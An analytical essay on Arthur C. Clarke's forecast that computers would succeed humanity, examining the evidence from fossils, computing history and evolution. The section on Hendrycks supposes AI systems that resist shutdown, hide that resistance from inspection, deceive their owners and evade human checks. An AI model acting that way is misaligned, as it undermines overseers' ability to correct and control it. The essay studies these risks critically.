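# Arthur C. Clarke and the mid-century forecasts that machines would make humanity obsolete

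## Clarke's essay and the period it came from

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was a British science-fiction writer who also wrote extensively about space travel and the future of technology. In July 1961 the American magazine Playboy printed his essay *Machina Ex Deux*, which argued that computers would come to think better than people and take over from them, and that nobody had reason to mourn this. A year later he included the essay in his book *Profiles of the Future* as a chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man". Stories about machines turning on their makers were already old, but Clarke presented his version as a forecast and was calm about an outcome that those stories treated as horrifying.

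Clarke used "obsolescence" for the state of a species whose abilities a newer kind of being has surpassed. His forecast is more plainly called machine succession, in which machines replace human beings as the most capable and dominant intelligence, whether or not any humans survive.

Clarke was an engineer and a campaigner before he was famous. The Clarke Foundation's short biography, *Arthur C Clarke*, gives his first professional sale as the story "Rescue Party", which he wrote in March 1945 and the magazine Astounding Science published in May 1946. In October 1945 the British journal Wireless World printed his proposal for relaying television around the globe from three satellites 22,000 miles above the Equator, where a satellite takes twenty-four hours to orbit the Earth and so stays over one spot. He also led the British Interplanetary Society, a club of space-flight enthusiasts. The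 bibliography that goes with Westfahl (2018), in *Arthur C. Clarke*, lists the chairman's addresses he gave there in 1947, 1951, 1952 and 1953. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Clarke, Arthur C. 1917–*, the success of *The Exploration of Space* (1951) and the novel *Childhood's End* (1953) let him write full-time. By the end of 1961 he had published nine novels. The film he is now best known for, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he wrote with its director, Stanley Kubrick, came out seven years later.

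Clarke had been writing on related subjects for a decade before the Playboy essay. Westfahl lists "Mind of the Machine" in the periodical Public Opinion in 1950 and "Man vs. Machine" in the magazine Seventeen in 1955. Professional futurists also took him seriously. Toffler's (1972) anthology *The Futurists* reprinted Clarke on the hazards of prophecy alongside work by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and the writer Robert Jungk.

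### What computers could do around 1961

Clarke wrote when electronic computers were about fifteen years old. In another chapter of the 1962 book, which the website Fabius Maximus reposted as *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future*, he wrote that thousands were in use. In the Playboy text he called them dwarf brains and high-speed morons that could do nothing beyond their instructions. But he also listed feats that almost everyone would have thought impossible until recently. Computers had translated from one language to another, composed music and played "a fair game of chess". He added that a few laboratory machines could learn from experience, explore their surroundings, or find mathematical proofs that surprised their makers.

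*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a survey of the same research for the business magazine Fortune, supports most of this list. The best example of a machine that learned was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM's research director. A game of checkers holds about 10<sup>40</sup> possible choices, far too many to search, so Samuel's program looked some moves ahead and weighed the opponent's replies. One routine stored past positions with their outcomes, and another improved how the program judged a position. The program came to beat Samuel consistently. The Logic Theory Program of 1956, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, found its own proofs for some theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. At least one of these proofs was shorter than the original. The Perceptron, a machine by the Cornell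 psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, learned to recognise letters and numbers by strengthening the connections that had led to right answers.

Clarke gave chess programs too much credit. Burck reported that as late as 1964 no program played much better than an advanced novice. Other programs also worked only within narrow bounds. One answered questions in English, but only about American League baseball teams, and another could work out how the members of a family were related. Researchers had made little progress on getting a machine to form concepts and generalise as people do, partly because a programmer had to write down each rule in minute detail, and people often cannot say what rule they use to sort the things they see.

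Researchers disagreed sharply about where this was heading. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still held to that in 1964. Samuel thought a machine could do only what people understood well enough to teach it, so people would always be on top. Burck treated the fear of an "intolerably inferior role" for mankind as one of three fears that computers had stirred up, along with mass unemployment and the habit of leaving moral decisions to machines. Clarke's forecast would therefore not have surprised readers of the time completely. He shared the optimists' expectations for machines, but went further than most of them in saying what the machines' success would mean for everyone else.

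### From magazine to book, and the later revisions

The magazine title plays on *deus ex machina*, the god lowered by a stage crane to resolve the plot of an ancient play. (Playboy's archive has the spelling "Deux", while Westfahl has "Deus".) The essay is now easiest to find in the last edition of the book. Arsov's blog post *Quotes* (2025) gives long extracts from that edition, with notes on what Clarke had changed.

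In his foreword to that edition, Clarke slightly misremembered the book as having begun in 1961, as a series for Playboy. Westfahl's bibliography lists eight Playboy pieces that were used in the book or drawn from it, but the earliest dates from July 1960, and the travel magazine Holiday had printed a version of the chapter on communications satellites in September 1959. The Clarke Foundation says he started the essays in 1958, which fits these dates better.

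*Profiles of the Future* came out in 1962. Clarke revised it in 1973, in 1982 (the American printing followed in 1984) and for a "Millennial Edition" in 1999. He reprinted the chapter on communications satellites almost unchanged, with a postscript, because events had turned it into history, but he updated the text of "The Obsolescence of Man" itself. Dreaming About Other Worlds' *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C. Clarke* (2010), a review of the 1980s edition, reports that facts had replaced much of the old speculation throughout the book and that Clarke had added new speculation to cover advances in computing.

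| Passage | Early wording | 1999 wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of computers since the first ones | a hundredfold (1961) | a millionfold |
| Chess | "a fair game" (1961) | "a good game", plus a line on Deep Blue |
| Which computers are "morons" | the great computers of today (1961) | most of today's computers |
| Room needed for a computer as complex as a brain | one floor of the Empire State Building (1962) | the inside of a skull, corrected to a matchbox |
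| Space probes with "tiny brains" | Prospectors and Rangers (1962) | Voyagers and Pathfinders |

Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In the line he added, Clarke says the match is already regarded as a turning point in history. Anyone who quotes the 1999 text as though it were the 1962 one will therefore credit him with predicting events that had already happened. Other passages are almost word for word the same in 1961 and 1999, including the opening on ape-men and their tools and the blunt announcement that the machine is going to take over.

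Clarke's change from "the great computers" to "most" computers matters more than his changes about hardware. By his own figures, computers had grown by a further factor of ten thousand between the two texts, yet he only qualified his description with the word "most". He partly acknowledged the difficulty. In a postscript dating the chapter to "the year 6 BH (Before HAL)", after the talking computer in *2001*, he wrote that a machine with HAL's abilities had proved far harder to build than any enthusiast for artificial intelligence had imagined, and that some of the enthusiasts' predictions now made embarrassing reading. He had himself thought 1992 a reasonable date for HAL when he was working on the script. He neither withdrew nor weakened the forecast.

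### What kind of forecast it was

Clarke's defence was that he was concerned "with what, not with when", and it made no difference to him whether a thing took ten years or ten thousand. The book's subtitle is "An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible", and in the 1999 foreword he explained that this meant "not the probable – still less the desirable". In the introduction he called it impossible to predict the future in any detail, and compared himself to a surveyor who walks the frontiers of an unexplored country and leaves the interior blank. He kept to technology because he thought that science had general laws from which one could extrapolate, while politics and economics had none. He let chapters contradict each other, following each possibility to its end without regard to competing ones.

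Clarke sorted forecasters' mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the facts but refuses to accept what they imply. His example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who declared powered flight impossible at about the time the Wright brothers were fitting an engine to a pair of wings. In a failure of imagination, the decisive fact is still unknown, and the forecaster does not allow for it. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, but within decades scientists were finding out by analyzing starlight with a spectroscope. Clarke drew his First Law from such cases. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible.

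Clarke's theory is lopsided because he chose only confident denials that failed, and these cannot show how often confident promises fail. He said that too much imagination is much rarer than too little, but gave no count. His own postscript about HAL is slight evidence to the contrary.

Clarke's method, a survey of the possible, could show only that machines could surpass people, but his essay said that they would. He relied on a principle from a chapter on travel to the stars, that anything possible in theory will be achieved sooner or later if no fundamental law of science prevents it. That principle is a claim about what people choose to do as much as about physics, and the 1999 foreword contains an awkward case for it. Astronauts reached the Moon and then stopped going, and Clarke conceded that the date of any return depended on politics and economics as much as on technology. A society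 that can abandon something it has already done can presumably also decline to do something that is merely possible.

He did not keep strictly to his other limits either. The book closed with a "Chart of the Future", which he revised for every new edition, and in the Playboy text he put a machine that could pass for a person in conversation decades away, "but not centuries". He had also ruled out discussing what is desirable, but the whole end of the essay is about it. His claim that people would have nothing to regret is a value judgement, which needs its own reasons because no survey of what is technically possible could support it.

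### The argument in five steps

Without the jokes and the digressions, the argument runs like this:

1. Tools made humans: the ape-men who picked up sticks and stones started the changes that produced *Homo sapiens* and put an end to the ape-men, and with the computer the cycle is starting again.
2. Machines can outthink us: nothing holds a machine down to the intelligence of its makers, and electronic parts can be far faster and smaller than brain cells.
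3. People are displaced: after a partnership that may be a brief golden age, and in which people may even join their bodies to machines, the living part becomes a hindrance and drops away.
4. The machines will not be hostile: the more intelligent a being is, the more it cooperates, so if a war ever comes, people will be the ones to start it.
5. The loss is no tragedy: no individual lives for ever, a species has no better claim to do so, and humanity will have been the bridge to something greater.

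Clarke did not claim to have originated the idea of a machine takeover. He called it a "tired old cliché", too worn by then for any self-respecting science-fiction magazine, and traced it back through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, *Frankenstein* and the Faust legend to Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth. He wrote that a minority had doubted for at least three thousand years that technology would end well, and that from the human point of view they were right. His own contribution was the claim that the human point of view would soon be neither the only one nor the most important.

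A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. Someone who agrees that machines will outthink and displace people, but denies that they will be friendly, is back at *Frankenstein*. It is also possible to grant that the machines will be perfectly friendly and still think it a disaster for people to end up as exhibits. Clarke's cheerful ending depends on both friendliness and the absence of tragedy, yet he spends far fewer pages on those two than on the engineering.

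Later writers use the term successionism for the view that machine succession would be good, or at least acceptable. In its strong forms, it holds that people should work to bring succession about. Clarke was a milder successionist, who told his readers not to regret their replacement but did not ask them to hasten it. Another later term, existential risk, means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of the future's potential. People who use the term disagree about whose potential counts. What Clarke described is an existential catastrophe if only the human future matters, even if the machines treat people kindly, but it might not be one if the machines' lives and achievements also count.

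## The claim that tools made humans and machines will succeed them

Clarke began his case with the ape-men. About a million years ago, as he told it, a primate discovered that its front limbs could hold sticks and stones, which were useful for killing game, digging up roots and fighting. Tools favored a different kind of body. A tool user had to walk upright and needed nimble hands, but he could manage without huge canine teeth because a sharp flint did their job better. Clarke called these traits "the specifications of *Homo sapiens*". Once some ape-men began to meet them, the older kinds were becoming obsolete, so the first tool users had "doomed themselves" by their discovery.

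Clarke concluded that it is truer to say that tools invented man than that man invented tools. Sticks and stones had caused the ape-men to evolve into humans, and he expected the cycle to start again with the computer, except that this time the tool itself would be the successor. He thought evolution from then on would be technological and far faster than biological evolution.

### Washburn's theory and the fossils

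Clarke was repeating respectable science when he claimed that tools made humans. In the Playboy text he quoted the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn of the University of California, who held that the success of the simplest tools "started the whole trend of human evolution". He probably found the sentence in Washburn's *Tools and Human Evolution* (1960), which Scientific American published ten months before Clarke's essay. The magazine's editors summarized the article as showing that tools are older than man and that prehuman primates gave rise to *Homo sapiens* by using them. Washburn had taken up the same subject a year earlier in *Speculations on the Interrelations of the History of Tools and Biological Evolution* (1959).

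The general idea was much older. In *All the hominins made tools*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks recounts an 1864 lecture in which Alfred Russel Wallace argued that tools, weapons and clothing shield the human body from natural selection. Wallace concluded that people had adapted through their minds while their bodies changed little. Charles Darwin also thought tools and weapons were very important to human evolution.

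Washburn's best evidence was brain size. Washburn and Howell (1960), in *Human Evolution and Culture*, gave a chimpanzee's brain as 350 to 450 cubic centimetres and a modern human's as 1,200 to 1,500. The australopithecines, the upright ape-men of Africa, had 450 to 550. Washburn and Howell believed that these creatures already used tools, so the brain must have tripled in size afterwards.

Clarke wrote in 1961 that people had learned only "in the last year or two" that the first tool users were not human. He was presumably thinking of Olduvai Gorge in what is now Tanzania, where Mary and Louis Leakey had found the skull of a small-brained ape-man among stone tools in 1959. His remark would have looked out of date a few years later, after Louis Leakey announced *Homo*-like fossils in 1964 and anthropologists came to credit the first stone tools to our own genus. In Scientific American's *Ancient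 Stone Tools Force Rethinking of Human Origins*, the archaeologist Hélène Roche recalls that when she started out, her colleagues were just getting used to tools 1.8 million years old.

Archaeologists have since found much older tools, including a 3.3-million-year-old set from Kenya (Wong 2017) that is far older than any known fossil of *Homo*. On present evidence, Clarke was right that the first toolmakers were not human, but his date was more than two million years too recent. He was still writing "about a million years ago" in 2003.

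His explanation of the human body has done much worse, because it needs the tools to come first.

| Find | Age in millions of years | What it is evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus*, Ethiopia | 4.4 | small canines, some upright walking |
| Laetoli footprints, Tanzania | 3.7 | upright walking |
| Stone tools west of Lake Turkana, Kenya | 3.3 | toolmaking |
| Ledi-Geraru jaw, Ethiopia | 2.8 | oldest known *Homo* |
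| Cut-marked bones at Bouri, Ethiopia | 2.5 | butchery with stone flakes |
| Olduvai tools, Tanzania | 1.8 | oldest stone tools that archaeologists knew in the 1960s |

*Ardipithecus* had small canines and walked on two legs at least part of the time, about a million years before the oldest known stone tools, which were found in Kenya. Some archaeologists doubt that these tools belong to so old a layer, and if they are right, the gap is even wider.

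Clarke counted sticks and naturally pointed stones as tools. These leave no recognisable trace, so the ape-men may have used tools for millions of years before they started chipping flakes. But chimpanzees also use sticks, and some crack nuts with stones. They have kept their big canines and still walk on their knuckles, so using simple tools is evidently not enough by itself to make a primate evolve towards a human body.

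Brains fit the theory better, since most of their growth came after stone tools. The toolmakers at Bouri, probably *Australopithecus garhi*, sliced out an antelope's tongue with a sharp flake. According to Facts and Details' *Pre-Homo Tools*, a compilation of press reports, the archaeologist Sileshi Semaw thinks that tools came first and larger brains later, with a diet richer in meat. Even so, the connection is looser than Clarke supposed. In the traditional scenario, toolmaking quickly set off a feedback loop between better tools and greater intelligence. Wong reports that the Kenyan find overturned that scenario. If ape-men made stone tools for most of a million years before brains grew much, toolmaking alone cannot have started the growth.

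Nor was the obsolescence "rapid". *Paranthropus*, a group of heavy-jawed ape-men, shared Africa with early *Homo* for over a million years.

The ape-men were Clarke's only worked example of his rule that those who invent a sufficiently good tool bring about their own replacement, and the example does not demonstrate the rule. This does not show whether computers will surpass people.

### The BBC interview and "Tomorrow's Explorers"

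Clarke repeated the argument on British television, in a clip that people now share online as an early prophecy of artificial intelligence. Scroll.in's *What writer Arthur C Clarke predicted about artificial intelligence 59 years ago* (2023) dates the clip to 21 September 1964 and credits the BBC Archive. TView's *Horizon* lists "The Knowledge Explosion" for that evening, with Clarke, the historian of science Derek Price and the novelist Nigel Balchin. Far Future Horizons (2014) traces the clip to the same episode. *Horizon* was a new BBC2 science series that had begun on 2 May that year, according to Physics Today's *The genesis of a TV science show* (2015). Clarke gave the interview at the New York World's Fair, as TechRadar's *We should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones* (2026) notes.

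In the transcription at *Quote Origin*, Clarke tells viewers that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future "won't be men or monkeys" but the remote descendants of the computers of his day, which he calls complete morons. He predicts that computers will start to think within a generation and eventually outthink their makers. He says organic evolution is nearly over and mechanical evolution will be thousands of times faster. He adds that people should feel privileged to be "stepping stones to higher things".

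As a precedent, Clarke said that we had superseded the Cro-Magnons and the Neanderthals. The Cro-Magnons were early modern Europeans of our own species, so nobody superseded them. The Neanderthals are a better example, but they were our cousins, whom our species displaced and sometimes interbred with. That has little to do with ape-men slowly evolving into something else, and Clarke moved from one to the other without mentioning the difference. By 1968 he was adding further stages, suggesting in a radio interview that the machines might in turn give way to "pure energy, or spirit".

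Clarke (2003) made his last long statement of the idea four decades after the first, in *Tomorrow's Explorers*, an introduction to Michael Benson's book of photographs taken by space probes. He reused whole paragraphs of the old essay and condensed the thesis to "tools invented man, who invented new tools, which replaced him". In 1961 he had written that the computer "is our successor", but now he wrote only that the probes "may well turn out to be" successors, and that people might become irrelevant instead of extinct.

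Clarke also made a new argument, that dogs and chimpanzees had gone into space before people did, and since the last Moon landing only machines had left for other worlds. He thought it would be "far too remarkable a coincidence" if this pattern meant nothing. But the pattern depends on where one starts counting. The Soviet probe Lunik II hit the Moon in 1959, as Clarke himself describes in the extracts that Arsov gives, before any human had flown in space. Machines have kept going to other worlds since then, while people went for a few years and stopped, largely for reasons of money and politics.

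The essay ends with the probes' descendants setting off for intergalactic space and leaving people "once more the masters of the Solar System". In this ending, machines do not replace human beings at home.

### Why space would favour machines

Clarke called space the greatest single stimulus to mechanical intelligence. People can live unprotected only in a thin layer of air. In 2003 he reckoned this as half a billion cubic miles, from sea level to a height of three miles, while telescopes swept a volume at least 10<sup>60</sup> times greater. If the known universe shrank to the size of the Earth, he wrote, the part where we can live without protection would be about the size of one atom. (This flatters us. The Earth has room for only some 10<sup>50</sup> atoms packed side by side, so by his own figures the habitable part would be billions of times smaller than an atom.)

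People could settle other worlds, but they would spend most of their effort on keeping their bodies at the right temperature and pressure. Machines tolerate a far wider range of both and can last through voyages of centuries. Clarke concluded that people might explore space, but only "creatures of metal and plastic" would ever conquer it.

This has held up well as a forecast that machines would travel farther into space than people. By 2003 four probes had travelled beyond the planets, while no astronaut had gone beyond low Earth orbit since 1972. It is weaker as an argument that machines will succeed humans. A machine operating near Neptune takes nothing from anyone on Earth, and most of the enormous volume in Clarke's comparison is vacuum, which is little more useful to a machine than to a person.

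He went further and said that space would make the machines cleverer. He thought intelligence develops through struggle, so that in ages to come "the dullards may remain on placid Earth". As evidence he cited whales, which he described as the most intelligent mammals when they returned to the sea some millions of years ago. Their brains are larger and potentially more powerful than ours, he argued, but they do not use them because the sea is unchanging and presents few challenges. Had they stayed on land, they might have been our equals.

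Palaeontologists have since found nearly the reverse. The ancestors of whales had small brains when they took to the water about fifty million years ago, and their descendants evolved large ones in the sea. Dolphins also use their large brains a great deal, for instance to hunt together and learn from one another.

Clarke's argument also has an internal difficulty. If machines are unaffected by cold, vacuum and long waits, these conditions are no struggle for them and cannot sharpen their intelligence. A probe between the stars is also in surroundings at least as monotonous as the deep ocean.

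Clarke recognized that machines could not have come first. Ores and minerals do not arrange themselves into computers, while living things can evolve from simple forms to complex ones, so intelligence on a planet probably has to begin with life. But he thought that "though intelligence can arise only from life, it may then discard it", perhaps after a period in which people merge with their machines. He answered the objection that living things repair and reproduce themselves by saying that the general principles of self-repairing and self-reproducing machines were already known. Knowing the principles is still far from having the machines, and computers still depend on mines, chip factories and power stations run by people.

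### Descendants and rivals

Even if Clarke had been right about the ape-men, his comparison would fail on the point most important to his argument, because the ape-men's successors were their own descendants. The population changed slightly in each generation until, much later, it was a different species, and no individual ape-man lost anything by the change. Computers carry none of our genes, so if they took over, it would be more like the arrival of a rival species, and people alive at the time would notice the change.

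Clarke's phrase "our mechanical offspring" partly obscures the difference between machines and biological descendants. Machines could certainly inherit languages, knowledge, designs and other things from us. But the evolution of the ape-men cannot show whether such heirs would be our successors in the sense that great-grandchildren are.

Samuel Butler, whom Clarke listed among his predecessors, had thought harder about how machines might evolve. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared, The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, published his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines were a kind of mechanical life, that they were evolving much faster than animals and plants, and that people who spent their days tending them were already becoming their servants. He called for every machine to be destroyed at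 once. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society has done roughly that.

*Erewhon* also addresses the objection that machines do not breed. Butler's imaginary author replies that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People could do the same for machines. It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant this. He denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that his target was the misuse of analogy, a warning that also applies to arguments from ape-men to computers.

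Evolution by natural selection can happen without genes if three conditions set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin are met. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses web browsers to show that software can meet all three. Early browsers differed, new versions kept most of the old code or imitated a rival's, and users dropped some and spread others. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 and replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, which had overtaken it. Browsers needed people to reproduce them, as Butler's clover needed bees.

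### Hendrycks and the opposite verdict

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, shares Clarke's expectation that machines will do better than people and spread at their expense, but he regards this as a catastrophe to be prevented.

His argument begins with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects many AI systems rather than one, because armies, companies and private users want different things. New systems will resemble old ones, since developers copy and adjust them and reuse their training data. Some will spread more than others, because customers adopt them and competitors imitate them.

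The next step in the argument is that this selection will be strong. Competition pushes companies and states to hand over more decisions to AI and to drop human checks that slow things down. Hendrycks imagines one firm that tells its system never to break the law and another that tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options and will tend to win. AI generations may also be so short that millions could pass within a human lifetime.

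He then argues that natural selection often favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads one's own information at the expense of others, whether or not anyone intends it. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. Among AI systems, the counterparts would be a system that is hard to switch off, one that gains influence, or one that merely seems useful to its owner.

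Hendrycks grants that cooperation evolves too, but he doubts that it would extend to us. Animals trade favours because each has something to offer, and people would soon have little to offer a far more capable machine. Animals also help their relatives, but we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. He therefore expects machines to cooperate mainly with one another.

The weak point is the strength of selection compared with deliberate design. An equation that Hendrycks relies on, by the geneticist George Price, makes the issue clear. It gives the change in the average value of a trait *z* from one generation to the next:

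w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is its average. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers any difference between an original and its copies. That difference is often small in biology, but in engineering it can account for the trait's entire change, because developers alter each version on purpose.

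In a hypothetical example, a tenth of all AI systems resist being switched off, and each of these leaves three copies for every two left by any other system. Their share rises to 14 per cent after one round of copying and about 87 per cent after ten. If engineers find and remove the trait in half of the affected copies every round, the share instead drops to 7 per cent after the first round and keeps falling. The outcome depends on whether people correct the trait faster than it spreads.

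Hendrycks would answer that selection favours the faults engineers miss. A system that hides its resistance survives inspection, and one that wrongly believes it is harmless also survives an honesty test. This is his best point, but it holds only if hidden faults are common and useful enough to spread.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue the other side by comparing AI development with domestication. Breeders select animals for a purpose, and the animals they produce are usually docile. Developers and customers might likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that machines would be dangerous if they went feral and copied themselves without supervision. Both sides therefore think that much depends on who does the selecting, a question Clarke did not raise.

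Hendrycks also gets some of his conclusion from how he defines selfishness. When an AI automates a task and puts someone out of work, he counts that as selfish behaviour, whether or not the AI intends it. In that sense selfish machines are nearly certain, because successful automation spreads at the expense of workers. The claim that machines will deceive their owners or seize power needs separate evidence, and his examples from lions and cuckoos are only suggestive.

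He thinks the process can be stopped. His proposals include better training objectives, an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, regulation, and alliances of cooperative AI systems to restrain the others. He considers each of these imperfect and wants to use them together.

### Whether evolution is going anywhere good

Clarke's engineering vocabulary makes it easy to read his history as a story of improvement. Ape-men are "earlier models", humans meet the "specifications", and the replaced are "obsolete". Engineers normally replace a model because the new one is better for some purpose. Natural selection has no purpose, and the winners need only have left more copies.

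Hendrycks warns against confusing evolution with progress. Evolution gave people an appetite for sugar and fat that makes them ill where food is plentiful, and a readiness to favour their own kin that contributes to racism. It also produces arms races in claws, shells and toxins that use up resources and often leave neither side better off. Groups in which everyone helps each other tend not to last, because a few cheats can live off the rest. If AI systems evolved in the same way, he argues, they could end up in permanent conflict, which would be bad for them too.

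His argument works against Clarke even if machine minds matter as much as human ones, because a successor that won by spreading fastest need not be wise, happy, or curious about the stars.

Clarke sometimes saw this himself. He described how whales gave up the struggle on land for a life of "simpleminded and innocent ecstasy", compared them with the nuclear submarines in the same waters, and wondered whether the whales had made the right choice.

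## Why machines would outthink their makers, and by when

Clarke's machines could replace people only if they became cleverer than their designers, which many of his readers thought impossible. He set out their objection in the 1961 Playboy text. In this view, engineers design a computer and plan everything it does, and no machine can show originality. A computer may work a million times faster than its designers, but a human brain could do the same work with enough time and patience.

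Clarke called the idea that machines could not outthink their makers "wholly fallacious" and compared the people who still believed it to the buggy-whip makers who used to laugh at stranded Model Ts. He also gave better arguments, the best of which he took from other people.

### Designers who lose to their own programs

The objection is weak because it assumes "enough time". If a computer does a million steps a second, a person checking one step a second without sleeping would need eleven and a half days to check one second of its work. A current graphics chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second, and checking one second of its work at the same rate would take more than thirty million years. Being able to do the same operations in principle would not protect people if the chip were running a program that worked against them.

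The claim that machines could not be original was already looking doubtful. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, recalled in 1962 that people at computing conferences used to say that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. Good thought the saying was becoming less convincing, because programs could now prove elementary theorems, and some of the proofs were better than the programmers would have found themselves.

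His example was the theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal angles at its base. Schoolbooks usually draw an extra line down the middle. A program had instead compared the triangle AOB with the same triangle read backwards, BOA. OA equals OB, and the angle at O is the same either way, so the two triangles are congruent and the base angles must be equal. (Pappus of Alexandria had found this proof some sixteen centuries earlier, so the program was original only by comparison with its programmers.)

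Clarke relied on Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that machines cannot be original, citing Arthur Samuel's checkers program. A simple game program scores each move using fixed weights for factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also adjusts its weights between games to those that would have best fitted the games won. Wiener said that after ten to twenty hours of this, Samuel's program played better than Samuel did.

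Samuel's program did only what he had told it to do, but he had told it how to learn, so he could not tell from his instructions how it would play a month later. Much of present-day AI works the same way. Engineers write the training procedure, then have to run experiments on the finished system to find out what it can do.

### Wiener's point about speed

Wiener also had an argument that does not depend on machines being clever. People can perhaps eventually understand anything their machines do, but they may understand it too late to act. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if he understands how cars work. Wiener imagined an automatic bottle factory set to maximize output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He compared such owners to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall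 over because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

Clarke concluded that machines less intelligent than people might escape from human control "by sheer speed of operation". On 1 August 2012, for example, a faulty and unintelligent program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and by then the firm had lost more than $400 million.

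But a machine's speed puts it beyond human control only where its decisions take effect before anyone can check them, and people can insist on a delay. American stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987 to give people time to think. Delays cost money, though, and a competitor may do without them. Hendrycks expects this pressure to strip out human checks. Wiener's argument therefore shows that people can lose control to a stupid machine, but whether they do depends a good deal on how much they are willing to pay for delays.

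Clarke used Wiener as an authority on what machines could do but left out most of what worried him. He quoted Wiener's thesis that machines can and do go beyond some of the limitations of their designers, followed by an ellipsis. In the original, Wiener added that in doing so "they may be both effective and dangerous". He warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also thought that slavery had always contained a contradiction, because owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and complete intelligence does not go with complete obedience. As machines became more capable, he wrote, the takeover that Samuel Butler had foreseen came nearer.

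Wiener was also more cautious about how clever machines would get. He ranked decisions by level. In a game, the lowest level is choosing a move, the next is choosing a policy for moves, the next is deciding which past games are still relevant to that policy, and so on. Wiener saw no fixed limit to how far up these levels machines could go, but he expected that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better.

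### The brain as proof that machines can think

Clarke made his simplest argument in *The Mind of the Machine*, a 1968 Playboy essay in which he returned to the subject after seven years. Everyone knows at least one thinking machine, he wrote, because everyone carries one on his shoulders, and "if the brain is not a machine, what is it?" Even if the brain differs from nonliving devices in some basic way, he added, that need not matter, since airplanes fly better than birds despite being made of quite different materials.

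Clarke expected the barrier between thinking and mechanism to fall as an earlier one had in chemistry. In the early nineteenth century chemists knew that living things consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but many thought that nobody could make the substances of life without some "vital principle". In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, in the laboratory.

The brain shows that matter can think if it is arranged correctly, but not that people can find the arrangement, that it would work in silicon, or that the result would be better than a brain. The chemical comparison is evidence that respectable scientists have believed in barriers that did not exist, but it does not help identify which of today's barriers are real.

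Clarke thought that flesh was poor material for a mind. He asked readers to close one eye and stare at the middle letter of PHOTOGRAPHY. The word blurs three or four letters to either side, which makes the eye a worse camera than the cheapest disposable one. He added that the body has to rebuild itself constantly, and marvelled that it had any energy left for thinking.

Clarke's facts about the eye are right, but they do little to support his argument. A cheap camera records the whole word sharply but cannot read it, while the brain builds a clear, wide scene from the eye's darting movements and understands it. That suggests that what the brain does with the signal matters more than the quality of the optics. His point about rebuilding is also weaker than he thought. The molecules in a brain do turn over, but most of the nerve cells in its outer layer, the cortex, are as old as the person.

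### Counting neurons and components

Clarke wrote that in the 1950s a famous neurophysiologist had claimed that an electronic copy of the brain would fill the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. Clarke made fun of this claim, which assumed the machine would use vacuum tubes. Transistors replaced them almost at once.

Clarke then made his own calculation. In Arsov's extracts from the 1999 edition, he treats each neuron (nerve cell) as one switch. There are about ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot, or 10<sup>11</sup> per cubic foot. He compared this with the number of components engineers could pack into a cubic foot.

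| Period | Components per cubic foot | How many times denser the brain is | Doublings needed to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | 10<sup>5</sup> | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1960s | 10<sup>6</sup> | 100,000 | 17 |
| 1970s | 10<sup>8</sup> | 1,000 | 10 |

Between the 1960s and the 1970s the density of electronics rose a hundredfold, doubling every year and a half. At that rate, ten more doublings would take fifteen years. On Clarke's figures, electronics should therefore have been as compact as the brain by about 1990, close to his date for HAL.

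Clarke's figures for the number and density of neurons in the brain were too low. In 2009 neuroscientists reported that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, after dissolving donated brains into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei. Clarke also took the brain's volume to be a tenth of a cubic foot, or 2.8 litres, which is about twice the true volume. With both corrections, the brain has nearly 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> neurons per cubic foot, about eighteen times his number.

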